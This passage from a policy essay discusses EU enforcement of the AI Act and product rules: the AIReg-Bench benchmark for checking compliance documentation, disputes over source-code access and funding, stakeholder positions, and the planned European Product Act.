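Software that reads compliance files is closer to everyday use. The Commission wants to make the most of AI in market surveillance by 2027, according to a summary by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. AIReg-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well language models check such files. It contains 120 excerpts from technical documentation for fictional AI systems. A language model wrote the excerpts, and legal experts marked whether each showed a breach of particular articles of the AI Act. A model does well if its verdicts agree with the experts'.

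A program that read every file as carefully as the New York Comptroller's staff read the hiring audits would do much better than a hurried official, and would let the two specialists spend more of their 400 days on tests.

But AIReg-Bench can't show whether a file that passes belongs to a safe system, because its excerpts don't describe real systems. Measuring that would require running the program on the files of real products and then testing the products, as EMC ADCO's campaigns did with lamps and USB hubs. Makers can also buy the same programs and revise their files until they pass. The files would improve, but they would be less useful to an authority that relied on them to choose which products to test.

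### Objections about secrets and cost

The power to access source code has drawn the strongest objection. CMS argues that access would be disproportionate in almost every case, because the code may be enormous, change continuously and be too difficult for most authorities to interpret. CMS is probably right about the difficulty, but the two conditions in Article 74 already meet much of the objection, and confidentiality rules cover anything an authority obtains. In the invented case, the specialists found the fault in the second week with no more access than a paying customer. Trade secrets are a good reason to test products from outside first, but a poor reason to check only the file, which also contains many secrets.

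Data access is a more serious difficulty, because a hiring tool's training data consist of other people's CVs and a leak would hurt those people as well as the company. Researchers have suggested supervised reading rooms and restricted accounts for outside evaluators of AI models. These measures would reduce the risk but add to the cost.

Nearly everyone wants more enforcement, but they disagree about who should do it and who should pay for it. The European Parliament (2025) called better funding and coordination of the authorities essential. Casolari and colleagues recommend combining EU money for shared computer systems, handling fees on e-commerce imports and, where the law allows, income from fines. They add that using fines mustn't compromise an authority's independence, which is a reasonable concern because an authority funded by fines has an incentive to find violations.

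Industry groups complain about weak enforcement as much as consumer groups do. The *Position paper on the European Product Act market surveillance* from Orgalim, an association of technology manufacturers, states that the system is "still not working as it should". Orgalim's members lose sales to importers who skip the rules. Orgalim supports an EU market surveillance authority with a limited mandate, and suggests that this authority check products sold to businesses, a category that includes hiring tools, because national authorities concentrate on consumer goods. The TÜV Association, which represents German testing companies that would gain from more testing, also calls for a stronger system in *Strengthening market surveillance* (2026).

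Consumer organisations focus more on the companies that sell the goods. BEUC's *Towards the EU Product Act*, a checklist from the European consumer federation, calls for liability for online marketplaces, more enforcement at EU level, more effective national authorities and closer cooperation with consumer groups. Marketplace liability could cover many products through a few companies. Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon account for more than 90% of the small parcels that enter the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages*.

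The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, concluded in April 2026 that the problem is enforcement, not the rules. Its rapporteur, Gertsein, wants authorities to publish the outcomes of their enforcement, which would cost little. If authorities also published the results of the paper check and the test for each product, anyone could calculate how often products pass the paper check but fail the test.

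France has called for an EU authority. In 2024 it joined Germany, Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland in asking for stronger powers over online platforms and better cooperation with customs.

### The European Product Act

Many of these demands are aimed at the European Product Act, the Commission's planned revision of the rules on market surveillance, on conformity assessment and CE marking, and on standards. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament in March that it expected to adopt the market surveillance proposal in the third quarter of the year.

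The Commission did not propose the package that quarter. On 6 October 2026 it proposed the part on standards, a regulation to replace the one from 2012. Three days later it completed its evaluation of the market surveillance law, which describes a second act that will cover market surveillance and conformity assessment together. An overview of EU product legislation kept by the law firm MAAK Law lists the standards proposal but no proposal for the second act. None of the package is law yet, and Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on any text.

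The likely content of the second act is known only in outline. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026) described a draft that would make online marketplaces liable, centralise enforcement and introduce a market surveillance fee. The fee could matter most for testing, if the money goes to laboratories and specialists. But the draft mainly targets illegal goods from China. If the fee is charged on imported goods, it will not apply to a hiring tool that an employer buys over the internet, and the authority that has to test the tool will still depend on its national budget.
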